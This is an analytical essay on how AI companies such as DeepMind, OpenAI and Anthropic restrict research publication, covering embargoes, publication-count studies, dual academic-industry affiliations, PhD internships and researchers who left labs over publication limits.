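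DeepMind refused to release some papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, a summary of the newspaper's report, says these included papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competing models. DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily says the company sometimes blocked papers on other developers' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile.

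These reasons protect the company's market position, reputation and relations with competitors. Some of the blocked papers may also have been risky to publish, since an attacker could exploit a flaw in OpenAI's model before OpenAI fixed it. But when a lab can block a paper for any of these reasons, it is hard for a researcher to know which one applied to hers. If she believes her employer is protecting its image, she may resent a delay she would have accepted for safety.

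The outlets that repeated the story all relied on the same newspaper report, so they do not confirm it independently. The details came from unnamed scientists, and scientists who talk to journalists may be more frustrated than their colleagues. DeepMind has nevertheless acknowledged the general change. It replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research ecosystem. According to ITdaily's summary of the reply, DeepMind still shares a lot of research but accepts that its policy has changed.

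DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Albergotti in January 2026 that there was so much commercial pressure that some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). He called this a shame but understandable.

DeepMind's reply and its scientists' complaints can both be accurate, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers a year and still block the one that would have helped its author most. The reported embargo also covers only strategic generative-AI papers. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules. But publishing AlphaFold does not reveal how to build a better chatbot, so the embargo might not affect it.

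So many teams work on generative AI that the embargo is likely to lose researchers their priority on many of the papers it does cover. In the earlier example of a field where a rival publishes the same result every three or four months on average, a six-month delay carried an 83 percent chance of being scooped. One scientist told the *Financial Times* that being forbidden to publish was "a career killer", though that describes a permanent ban better than a six-month delay.

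The harm also depends on whether authors may submit to a conference during the embargo. NeurIPS keeps papers confidential during review, which took about twenty weeks in 2026. An author who submitted on the first day of a 26-week embargo would have to wait only six more weeks after acceptance to publish. If she could not submit until the embargo ended, she would get a decision at least 46 weeks after finishing the paper. A lab could therefore limit the harm to careers by allowing confidential submission immediately, though reviewers would then see the work early. ICLR would be unsuitable because it makes submissions public.

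### What publication counts show

If labs have become more secretive, they should be publishing fewer papers, or fewer of the kind that competitors want. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

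Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Excluding Meta, this was the largest drop of any institution, in both absolute and relative terms. Strauss and colleagues, citing the *Financial Times* report, suggest that the lab may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons, but they also point to its shift from pure research to building Gemini.

Output also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. The three universities had no chatbot to protect, and interest in generative AI was growing quickly, so it would be surprising if their researchers had really written much less about it. Part of the fall may be due to incomplete data, since most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a free online database that may not yet have recorded all the papers from 2024. DeepMind's larger fall still needs an explanation, but not all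 of it should be attributed to secrecy.

Even after the fall, the figures support DeepMind's claim to publish widely. Google and DeepMind together contributed 969 papers over the whole period, more than any other institution, including Carnegie Mellon with 878. OpenAI contributed 64 and Anthropic 62. The labs differ greatly in size, so these totals do not show how likely an individual researcher was to publish. The 969 includes papers from the rest of Google, so it does not show the effect of DeepMind's rules alone.

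Counting a lab's published papers over several years could help distinguish an embargo from a ban. Suppose a lab finishes 100 papers a year, spread evenly, and in January starts to delay 40 percent of them by six months. It will publish 80 papers that year, because 20 move into the next. In the second year it will publish 100 again, because the 20 papers held over from the first year replace the 20 that move into the third. If output stays low after the first year, the embargo cannot be the whole cause. The lab must be withholding papers permanently, doing less research or working on other subjects.

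The data are too rough for a precise estimate. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's own website, so their count for Meta is probably too low. Their dataset also lacks the full record of one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. After dividing papers among institutions, they credit the companies with 1,527 papers in one table but 1,272 in another.

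*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences over an earlier period, 1998 to 2022. The share whose acknowledgements mentioned company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The fall roughly matches the decline in papers with industry authors that Coakley and colleagues found.

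A company's name in the acknowledgements is a poor guide to what its own staff may publish. A university paper funded by Google counts as industry-funded, but a paper by Google employees might not if it acknowledges no funder. The data exclude NeurIPS and end before GPT-4 and Google's rule that products come first, so they cannot be used to measure the effects of either. At most, they show that companies' presence at these conferences had started to shrink before the best-known restrictions.

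Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may have shifted to publishing through their own channels. Meta released its paper on the LLaMA language model on arXiv, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its website. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention pressure to cut costs and the pandemic, which encouraged the use of preprints. A company with famous products hardly needs a conference to attract readers, but a junior author may still need one. If she is one of hundreds of names on a company report that no conference has reviewed, a hiring committee will struggle to tell what she contributed.

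### What the counts leave out

A lab can publish as many papers as before while revealing much less in each. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data, but the company's 2023 report on GPT-4 did neither. Each counts as one publication, so counting publications would miss the difference. Researchers could measure this kind of withholding by checking each paper for a fixed list of details, such as model size, data sources and training cost, much as Coakley and colleagues checked papers for code and data.

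Labs have also moved some of their findings into system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. Strauss and colleagues excluded these from their count, so a lab that replaced three papers on testing with a detailed system card could appear more secretive than it was. The researchers who ran the tests might still be worse off, because a system card does not go through conference review.

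A lab's paper count can rise or fall because its researchers change topics, even if its publication rules stay the same. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", "transformer" and "GPT", so if a DeepMind researcher moved from language models to nuclear fusion, her new papers would usually not be counted. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they counted everything on the labs' research pages as generative AI, except system cards, product promotion and duplicates. Papers on a new topic would still count for those two labs, which makes comparisons between labs less reliable.

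A lab can also publish less without rejecting any papers, by moving researchers onto products or by giving research teams too little computing power to finish their experiments. According to Nolan, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors over the previous year, some of them to Gemini projects. ITdaily reports that Gemini teams get more resources than research teams.

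### Publishing safety research but keeping training methods secret

Some labs now publish research on making AI safe while withholding how they train their best models, much as OpenAI predicted in its charter. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to use human feedback in training, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

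Delaney and colleagues argue that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract customers and the best staff. Recruits can publish conference papers, earn citations and build a public reputation at a company that keeps its most valuable methods secret. This arrangement may appeal especially to the scientists in Sauermann and Roach's survey who wanted to contribute to society.

Publishing safety research can sometimes be harmful, however. Delaney and colleagues see little problem with publishing interpretability research, but they think some research on defending models against attack is safer to keep private, because attackers could learn how to defeat the defences. Safety research can also have commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more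 helpful. A lab that published all its safety research would therefore give competitors some valuable training methods, so publication review has to cover safety teams as well.

Companies may also prefer to publish safety research that does not embarrass them. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' concerned high-risk uses and problems of deployed systems, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Since the universities' share was also low, corporate censorship can explain little of the neglect. Outside researchers lack access to the companies' data on how people use these systems, which makes such papers harder to write.

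OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for its alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI compares the blog to a lab notebook. It is partly for work that OpenAI would not otherwise have published, including ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. This lets researchers put a public date on more of their findings. But a blog post is not peer reviewed, so it would probably earn them less career credit than a conference paper.

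Selective publication has not stopped Anthropic from recruiting. According to figures Nolan obtained from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for every one who left. It also hired 25 percent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, more than any other employer. Zeki's founder said DeepMind's losses coincided with its tighter publication rules. But a researcher who left because she wanted to publish training methods would have gained little by moving to Anthropic. Some who moved may have wanted to publish safety research, and others may have wanted shares before the company's stock market listing.

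The benefits of this arrangement depend on a researcher's job. Someone who studies a model's internal workings may publish several papers a year, while a colleague who makes the same model cheaper to train publishes none. According to Albergotti, a common view inside the labs is that people change employers so quickly that "the research might as well be published". If so, the second researcher's reputation may reach other labs through former colleagues, even without papers.

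## Dual affiliations and PhD internships as routes to publication

Some researchers work for a company while still belonging to a university, either as professors with dual affiliations (posts at both) or as doctoral students on internships. A company that wants to recruit them has to let them publish some of their work.

### How professors divide their time

The best-known dual affiliation is LeCun's. When Mark Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013 to start Facebook's AI lab, LeCun said he would not leave New York University (NYU), and Facebook agreed. He told the NYU Center for Data Science that he would keep teaching and keep his students and postdocs, but would step down as the centre's director. By 2018 he was spending 80 percent of his time at Facebook, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). He stayed at the company until 2025, and Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* lists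 him as chairman of a new company, AMI Labs, and still as a professor at NYU. A researcher who keeps a university post does not need a new department to hire her when she leaves a company, so a gap in her publication record does her less harm.

Facebook built much of its lab through dual affiliations. Facebook (2018) named professors at McGill, Georgia Tech, Tel Aviv and other universities who split their time between Facebook and their university, and said they could continue to teach and advise students "while publishing papers regularly". The company also gave millions of dollars to the universities it hired from. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook set up labs near those universities so that professors would not have to move.

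Patel, Rexford and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, interviewed senior people in universities, companies and government about dual affiliations. Professors had commonly consulted for one day a week and over the summer. By 2019 they often split their time equally between university and company, or spent only one day a week at the university, and some arrangements had no end date. Patel and colleagues had no detailed measurements of how common this was.

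The University of Washington's computer science school has unusually clear rules on joint employment, described in *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) by UIDP, a network of universities and companies. After two years under the ordinary leave policy, a professor can take up to 33 percent leave with no time limit, or up to 50 percent for four years. After those four years, she must cut her leave to 33 percent or resign half of her university post. The school reviews each case annually. Ed Lazowska, a professor there, said that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero." In January 2024, 19 of the school's 75 tenure-track professors also worked for companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and NVIDIA.

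### Who owns the work and who can hold it back

UIDP's *Sample Waiver Letter* (2021) shows one way to divide ownership of a dually affiliated professor's work. The university gives up any claim to what she creates while working at the company or using the company's resources, and the company gives up any claim to what she creates at the university. The letter covers ideas and trade secrets as well as code and patents.

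Suppose a professor works at a lab from Monday to Thursday and at her university on Friday. The lab owns a training method she devises on Thursday, but has no claim to one she and a student devise on Friday using the university's computers. If Friday's method builds on Thursday's, the letter does not make clear who owns the combination. She can avoid the problem by keeping her university research on a different subject. When LeCun joined Facebook, he expected to move his NYU lab from applications towards principles, though he did not say ownership was the reason.

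Patel and colleagues describe two other approaches. A university can automatically give the company a free, non-exclusive licence to whatever the professor produces on campus, or both sides can put everything in the public domain. Either arrangement gives the company less reason to object to a paper, at least for work done at the university.

Ownership does not determine who approves a paper. UIDP's letter leaves the professor's employment contract with the company unchanged, and that contract may require publication review. UIDP (2020) lists "ability to publish" separately from intellectual property and data rights among the points a joint employment agreement should settle. Patel and colleagues found that even professors who spent a day a week at a company were signing contracts with non-disclosure terms.

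University rules limit how far professors can sign away the right to share their results. The University of Nebraska says that its faculty are obliged to share results and discourages them from giving up the right to do so, but it accepts reasonable delays. This rule might allow a six-month embargo, but a permanent ban would be hard to defend. Other rules deal mainly with time and ownership. The University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020) limits the time professors can spend on outside work and sets out what they must disclose or get approved in advance. The University of Washington (2018) asks for a patent agreement when outside work is likely to involve invention.

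Companies have described their restrictions as light. LeCun told GeekWire that Facebook was "not too possessive about IP", and Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who had joined Facebook, told Axios that researchers could publish results that reflected badly on the company. Zoubin Ghahramani, then a Cambridge professor and Uber's chief scientist, said he had to be careful with commercially sensitive information but that the norm favoured openness. *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018) reports that a DeepMind spokeswoman said the company did not influence whom its joint appointees worked with elsewhere, but she did not answer when asked whether it restricted what they published.

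These statements all date from 2018, before labs tightened their rules on generative AI and Meta reorganised its research lab. Smith (2025) saw LeCun's planned departure as a sign of disagreement about the role of research in an industry driven by product deadlines. Professors negotiating a dual affiliation now should therefore get their publication rights in writing.

### The bargain behind a PhD internship

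A PhD intern typically spends three summer months at a company. She gets interesting problems, data, computing power and higher pay than a university research assistant, and hopes to leave with a paper. The company gets skilled labour and a chance to assess a potential hire. Patel and colleagues found that companies were competing harder for these students and trying to keep in touch with them throughout the PhD.

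An intern is usually a temporary employee, so her paper goes through the company's publication review like any other. Her university supervisor can advise but can't approve it on the company's behalf. She is also in a weak position to argue, because she may be back at her university, without access to the code, by the time reviewers ask for changes.

Three months is also a short time to finish a paper. Patel and colleagues report that students often extend their work with a company to complete research they began as interns. An embargo can delay publication further. Suppose an intern finishes her experiments at the end of August 2025 and the company imposes a six-month embargo. If she has to wait until it ends to submit the paper, she could send it to NeurIPS in May 2026 and would hear the decision in late September, almost thirteen months after her internship. If she applied for jobs in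 autumn 2025, she would have no public work from the internship to show employers.

Under UC Davis' *Faculty Responsibility to Students*, if a student's company work is related to her education, the company cannot restrict her in ways that conflict with her university obligations, and she must be free to publish the results of those obligations without delay. She can also work for a company in her own time and sign away the right to publish, but she must keep that work completely separate from her degree. If the company blocks a paper from that work, she therefore cannot turn the project into a thesis chapter instead.

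UC Davis also bars students from the first kind of work if their adviser has a significant financial interest in the company, and from the second if any member of their doctoral committee does. This would often rule out an internship at the lab where a dual-affiliated adviser holds shares. The University of Washington manages the same conflict by giving the student an additional adviser. The UC Davis rule protects students more firmly, but it may keep them out of the lab where their adviser could help them most.

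Some PhD students spend much longer with a company than interns do. In 2018 Facebook increased the number of doctoral places at its Paris lab from 15 to 40 under CIFRE, a French scheme in which companies employ PhD students. A CIFRE student could lose most of her thesis if the company became secretive halfway through, whereas an intern would lose only a summer's work. Patel and colleagues warned more generally that a student's degree could come to depend on maintaining a relationship with a company.

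### Fellowships for outside researchers

A lab can also pay people to do research without giving them access to its secrets. In late 2024, Anthropic announced a fellowship that paid outside researchers to work on AI safety for six months with mentors from its staff. The stated goal was for fellows to produce a public output, such as a paper, using openly available models and public interfaces. This posed little risk to Anthropic because fellows could not reveal training methods they had never seen.

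Facebook's 2018 programme supported students who either worked with its researchers and their own professors or studied topics of interest to Facebook under their professors' direction. In the second case, the company influences the research by choosing whom to fund and may not need to review the paper.

Labs can stop offering fellowships when their priorities change. In December 2023 OpenAI offered graduate students one-year fellowships worth $150,000, as part of a $10 million grant programme on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme the following May. A student who plans her research around such funding takes a risk even if the lab doesn't restrict publication.

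### How often academics and companies publish together

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied about 127,000 papers posted in arXiv's AI category from 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to label each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. A mixed paper lists at least one university and one company.

Larger teams are more likely to include both kinds of author by chance, so Maganur and Kejriwal calculated a Normalized Collaboration Index:

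index = observed share of mixed papers ÷ share expected if authors teamed up at random

Suppose 70 percent of authors are academics and 30 percent work in industry. A randomly chosen team of five would be all academic with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, and all industry with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2 percent. The other 83 percent would be mixed. If only 20 percent of papers are actually mixed, the index is 0.20 ÷ 0.83, or 0.24.

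The monthly index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, and rose to between 0.33 and 0.47 after Maganur and Kejriwal estimated the affiliations of the unknown papers. They conclude that a lasting institutional divide suppresses collaboration. But people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so the index would be well below 1 even if companies had no secrets and universities had plenty of computing power. The calculation also sets a single author's chance of producing a mixed paper at zero, although a professor with a dual affiliation can produce one alone.

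Changes over time are more informative about secrecy. Maganur and Kejriwal's counts give these shares:

| Year | Papers | Mixed, as first labelled | Mixed, after assigning unknown papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 20% | 27% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 22% | 27% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 21% | 25% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 19% | 25% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 17% | 28% |

The first set of shares suggests that collaboration has declined since 2022, but the second does not. The model could not classify 37 percent of the 2025 papers, so Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand to estimate how many were mixed, and found 15. Because the sample was so small, the true share of mixed papers in 2025 could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 33 percent. The data therefore show no clear fall in joint publication as labs became more secretive, but a modest fall could easily have gone undetected.

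By the same counts, arXiv received 7,441 mixed papers and 2,594 papers by industry authors alone in 2025, so about three in four papers with a company author also had an academic one. The proportion was similar in 2021. Some of those academics were interns or dual appointees and others were collaborators who never worked for the company, but Maganur and Kejriwal did not separate the two groups.

Footnotes in many machine learning papers identify authors who did the work as interns, so researchers could count these papers. To learn how often companies block such papers, they would also need to know how many interns finished projects that were never published.

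### Whether these routes limit secrecy or change the topics

These routes may limit secrecy because professors and students have bargaining power. A tenured professor can return to her university if a company blocks her papers, and students can warn one another about a lab where interns never publish, so a company that depends on both cannot keep everything secret. Dual affiliations also let people who know a lab's research problems teach students and publish on related questions, which a full-time employee might have no time or permission to do.

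Critics reply that the company still chooses the problems. In a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", Ben Recht and two other professors argued that dual affiliation harms students and holds back research. Patel and colleagues heard of students who quietly complained that they got less time with their adviser because they were not working on the company's problems, and thought other students might choose such problems to get more.

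*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) offers some quantitative support, based on papers listed with their code on Papers with Code. Mixed academic-industry teams had research questions and practices closer to industry's than purely academic teams did, and their papers and code were more successful. The similarity to industry could arise because companies steer academics or because they seek out academics who already share their interests. Comparing the same students' topics before and after an internship would help distinguish these explanations.

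Labs that publish safety research but keep their training methods secret can divide work between interns and permanent staff along the same line. If a lab assigned all 20 of its interns to interpretability and public benchmarks, every intern could publish a paper while the lab kept its most valuable work just as secret as before.

The evidence suggests that these routes steer people toward publishable topics more than they limit secrecy, since people choose topics before publication review begins and a company has little reason to give an intern a project it expects to block. The routes probably increase openness most when a company has no strong objection to a paper but would not have bothered to write it without a student who needed a publication.

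PhD interns' need to publish makes it harder to withhold a dangerous result. If an intern discovers a way around a model's safeguards in her second month, she has little time to start another project, and the result she should perhaps withhold is her only possible paper from the summer. A lab could reduce the pressure by giving her a second, harmless project from the start, or by extending her contract so she can finish a different paper.

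## Researchers who left AI labs after publication limits

An intern who can't publish her work returns to her university when the summer ends, but a permanent employee has to resign to escape the same limits, which harms the lab if many employees do it. Few researchers who have left AI labs have publicly blamed publication limits, and most departures have several plausible causes.

### People who blamed the limits themselves

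Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of AI models, joined Google Brain in 2018 after his PhD and left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder over several years, until he could no longer effectively do the work he thought most important. He blamed DeepMind's leaders, not his colleagues or immediate managers.

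Carlini believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that papers should state results plainly, without publicity or legal hedging. He thought DeepMind's leaders shared neither belief. To outsiders he seemed to be publishing as usual, but he wrote that he managed it only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". A more junior colleague might have given up.

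He kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders cannot tell which papers DeepMind obstructed or why. He announced his departure about four weeks before the *Financial Times* reported DeepMind's embargo, and his complaints were about security research, not commercially valuable training methods. He thinks labs must learn from one another to make AI secure, so a lab that withheld security research purely to protect the public could also lose researchers like him.

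Carlini had also considered starting a security non-profit and, briefly, applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before their release. He spent more than twenty hours talking to its staff, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and became fairly confident that they shared his views on publishing security work. He said Anthropic treats safety as research and publishes it, but treats training its best models as product work and keeps it private. That suited him because he didn't need the freedom to publish everything.

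He acknowledged that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He committed to only one year and warned readers never to trust a company completely. If labs make exceptions for the people they most want to hire, they can keep strict rules for everyone else and still lose few of their top researchers.

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, gave publication limits as one of several reasons. He had led research on AI policy and advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for much more capable systems. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on every topic he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions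 of OpenAI's policy, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted more independence and felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

The evidence about OpenAI's economists is less direct. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a December 2025 WIRED report that relied on four unnamed people. They said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two employees. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 after concluding that high-quality research had become hard to publish. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm.

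Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED, so the public knows his message only through other people. But he wrote it when he left, so it is better evidence than a later recollection. Futurism's *Closed Book* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent a memo soon afterwards saying the company should "build solutions", not just publish research on "hard subjects". Cunningham then joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*. A wish to publish explains a move to a non-profit better than a wish for higher pay does.

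Brundage and Cunningham worked on policy and economics, where a paper can embarrass a company without helping its competitors. Their cases are therefore weak evidence about how machine learning researchers react when a lab keeps a training method secret.

### People who left over how labs choose research

LeCun's departure from Meta was mostly about control and scientific direction, judging by his complaints in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which summarises his interview with the *Financial Times*. He objected to reporting to Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old executive who he said had no experience of research. He also thought that large language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, while Meta's new recruits were committed to them. He believed that people at Meta would have liked him to stop saying this publicly, which is pressure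 on a scientist's speech but not the same as blocking his papers.

Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research at OpenAI, announced in January 2026 that he was leaving after almost seven years. NDTV Profit's *'Hard To Do At OpenAl'* reports that he wanted to pursue kinds of research that were hard to do at the company. He was referring to which projects he could work on, not whether he could publish them.

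Complaints about publication limits can be hard to separate from complaints about research direction. A lab that wants to keep a subject private may stop funding it, and a researcher who loses her project never reaches publication review. But the remedies differ. More freedom to publish might have kept Carlini at DeepMind, while LeCun would still have had a boss and a research programme he disagreed with.

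### Anonymous testimony

According to ITdaily, some former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* anonymously in 2025 that they had left directly because of publication limits. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one who thought the company now cared more about products and less about "getting research results out for the general public good". A researcher still at DeepMind said they could not imagine it releasing the transformer paper now.

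These people may have spoken more freely because they were anonymous. But readers can't find out where they went next, whether they also received a large pay rise, or how many colleagues left for the same reason.

Dissatisfaction at DeepMind also began well before the embargo. Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, counted 16 former employees who had started companies in the previous twelve months, up from seven the year before. One research scientist told Smith he had left partly because he doubted that his fundamental research would survive the demand for commercial results. Another founder, by contrast, wanted to release products faster than a large listed company would allow. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French AI company Mistral, said he had left because DeepMind was "not innovative enough".

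### Founders with mixed motives

Several senior DeepMind researchers have since founded companies. Nolan reports that David Silver, who led work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round and is now worth $5.1 billion. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked with Silver on AlphaGo, and Misha Laskin left in 2024 to found Reflection AI, before the *Financial Times* reported the embargo.

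In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Dean indicated to the *New York Times* that he would have more freedom there to pursue scientific discoveries, and that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Publishing a valuable method would be one such decision, but he did not promise to do so. It would be odd if publication limits had driven him out, since he reportedly told Google's staff in 2023 that products would come before papers.

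Neither Nolan nor Axios reports whether any of these three companies will let its researchers publish. OpenAI's history suggests that even a promise to publish would reveal little until the companies have something to sell. Investors who have put a billion dollars into a company have the same reason as Google to keep a profitable method from competitors. Google itself will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing power.

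### Zeki's data on staff movements

Zeki Data tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Average yearly staff growth since 2022 | Share of people leaving DeepMind in the past year who joined this lab |
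|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | About 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |

A lab's ratio of arrivals to departures can fall because more people leave or because it hires fewer. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 10 leave each year. If it hires 120 in a year, it more than doubles in size and has a ratio of 12. If it hires 20, the ratio is 2, although its staff are equally likely to leave in both cases. Anthropic's rapid growth similarly accounts for much of its high ratio.

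DeepMind's starting ratio of 12 to 1 may also be inflated, because DeepMind merged with Google Brain that quarter and Zeki may have counted Brain's researchers as arrivals. Nolan does not explain how Zeki treated the merger.

DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Publication limits may have put off some applicants, but the share would have shrunk anyway as Anthropic, Mistral and others began hiring in the region.

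### Why the timing does not show the cause

Zeki's researchers say that DeepMind's stricter publication rules, which coincided with its loss of staff, may have made the lab less attractive. But much else changed between 2023 and 2026. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) blames delays and exhaustion. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of generous offers from competitors, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock market listing.

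These causes can reinforce each other. Some people at Google told Axios that low morale was partly why Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late. A late model makes the lab look less successful, which gives ambitious researchers another reason to leave.

The departures that made the most news in 2026 are poor evidence of a wish to publish. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper who had helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic two days later. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists what leading researchers weigh when choosing a lab, including money, computing power, the company's prospects and trust in its leaders, but the list does not include publication. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind since it came out in 2021, or about 11 percent a year, which is not obviously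 high for researchers in such demand.

Other researchers have resigned on principle over matters unrelated to publication. Turner (2026) explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he left after Google signed a military contract without the restrictions he had campaigned for. Tangermann reports in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

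If the embargo were driving people out, departures should have risen most among those whose papers it covers. Zeki's data on expertise allow a rough check. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year but only 15.6 percent of those who joined. This fits the embargo explanation, but competitors also offer the most money to people with these skills.

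Zeki calls this difference a net loss, but it may be a loss only in relative terms. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left over the whole year, it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 departures. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would need quarterly departure figures from before and after the embargo began, for staff whose papers it covered and for staff whose papers it did not.

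Sixty percent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are secretive about training methods too, yet both have been growing much faster than DeepMind. Secrecy may still make recruitment more expensive, but staff counts don't measure that cost.

### What restrains people who leave

Some DeepMind employees in Britain have non-compete agreements that stop them from joining a competitor straight after they leave. According to TechSpot, former staff told Business Insider that these often lasted six months for people on projects such as Gemini and a year for senior researchers. Some spend this time on garden leave, fully paid but barred from working elsewhere. British courts can enforce such agreements if they are a reasonable way to protect the employer's legitimate interests, while California bans them. Google said it used them selectively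 and that its contracts were in line with the market.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works for Microsoft, said employees wrote to him every week "in despair" about these terms. He recruits for a competitor, so he would benefit if employees could leave more easily. But a year is a long wait in a field where experiments can take weeks, and former employees said some start-ups were unwilling to hold a job open.

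Garden leave also makes staff data harder to interpret. A researcher who resigned over the embargo in April 2025 might not have appeared at a new employer until April 2026. Economists could use the difference in law by checking whether DeepMind's Californian staff began to leave sooner after the publication rules changed than their colleagues in London did.

Confidentiality agreements usually still apply after someone leaves. A researcher who resigns because her lab blocked a paper therefore normally can't publish it from her next job, though she may be free to publish the work she does there. Resigning thus helps her later career more than it helps the public learn the result.

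Some DeepMind contracts in Britain also forbid staff from ever criticising the company. The clause became widely known on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit for the same reason, posted the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. Dozens of current employees then discussed it on an internal message board.

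A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google has also removed the lifetime restriction from new employees' contracts, but not from existing ones. Some staff want Google to amend those too, because a promise not to enforce a term gives them less certainty than removing it would.

The Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to reveal a failure such as a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. A paper showing that a product was dangerous might qualify, but a complaint that managers had delayed a paper to keep a method from competitors probably would not.

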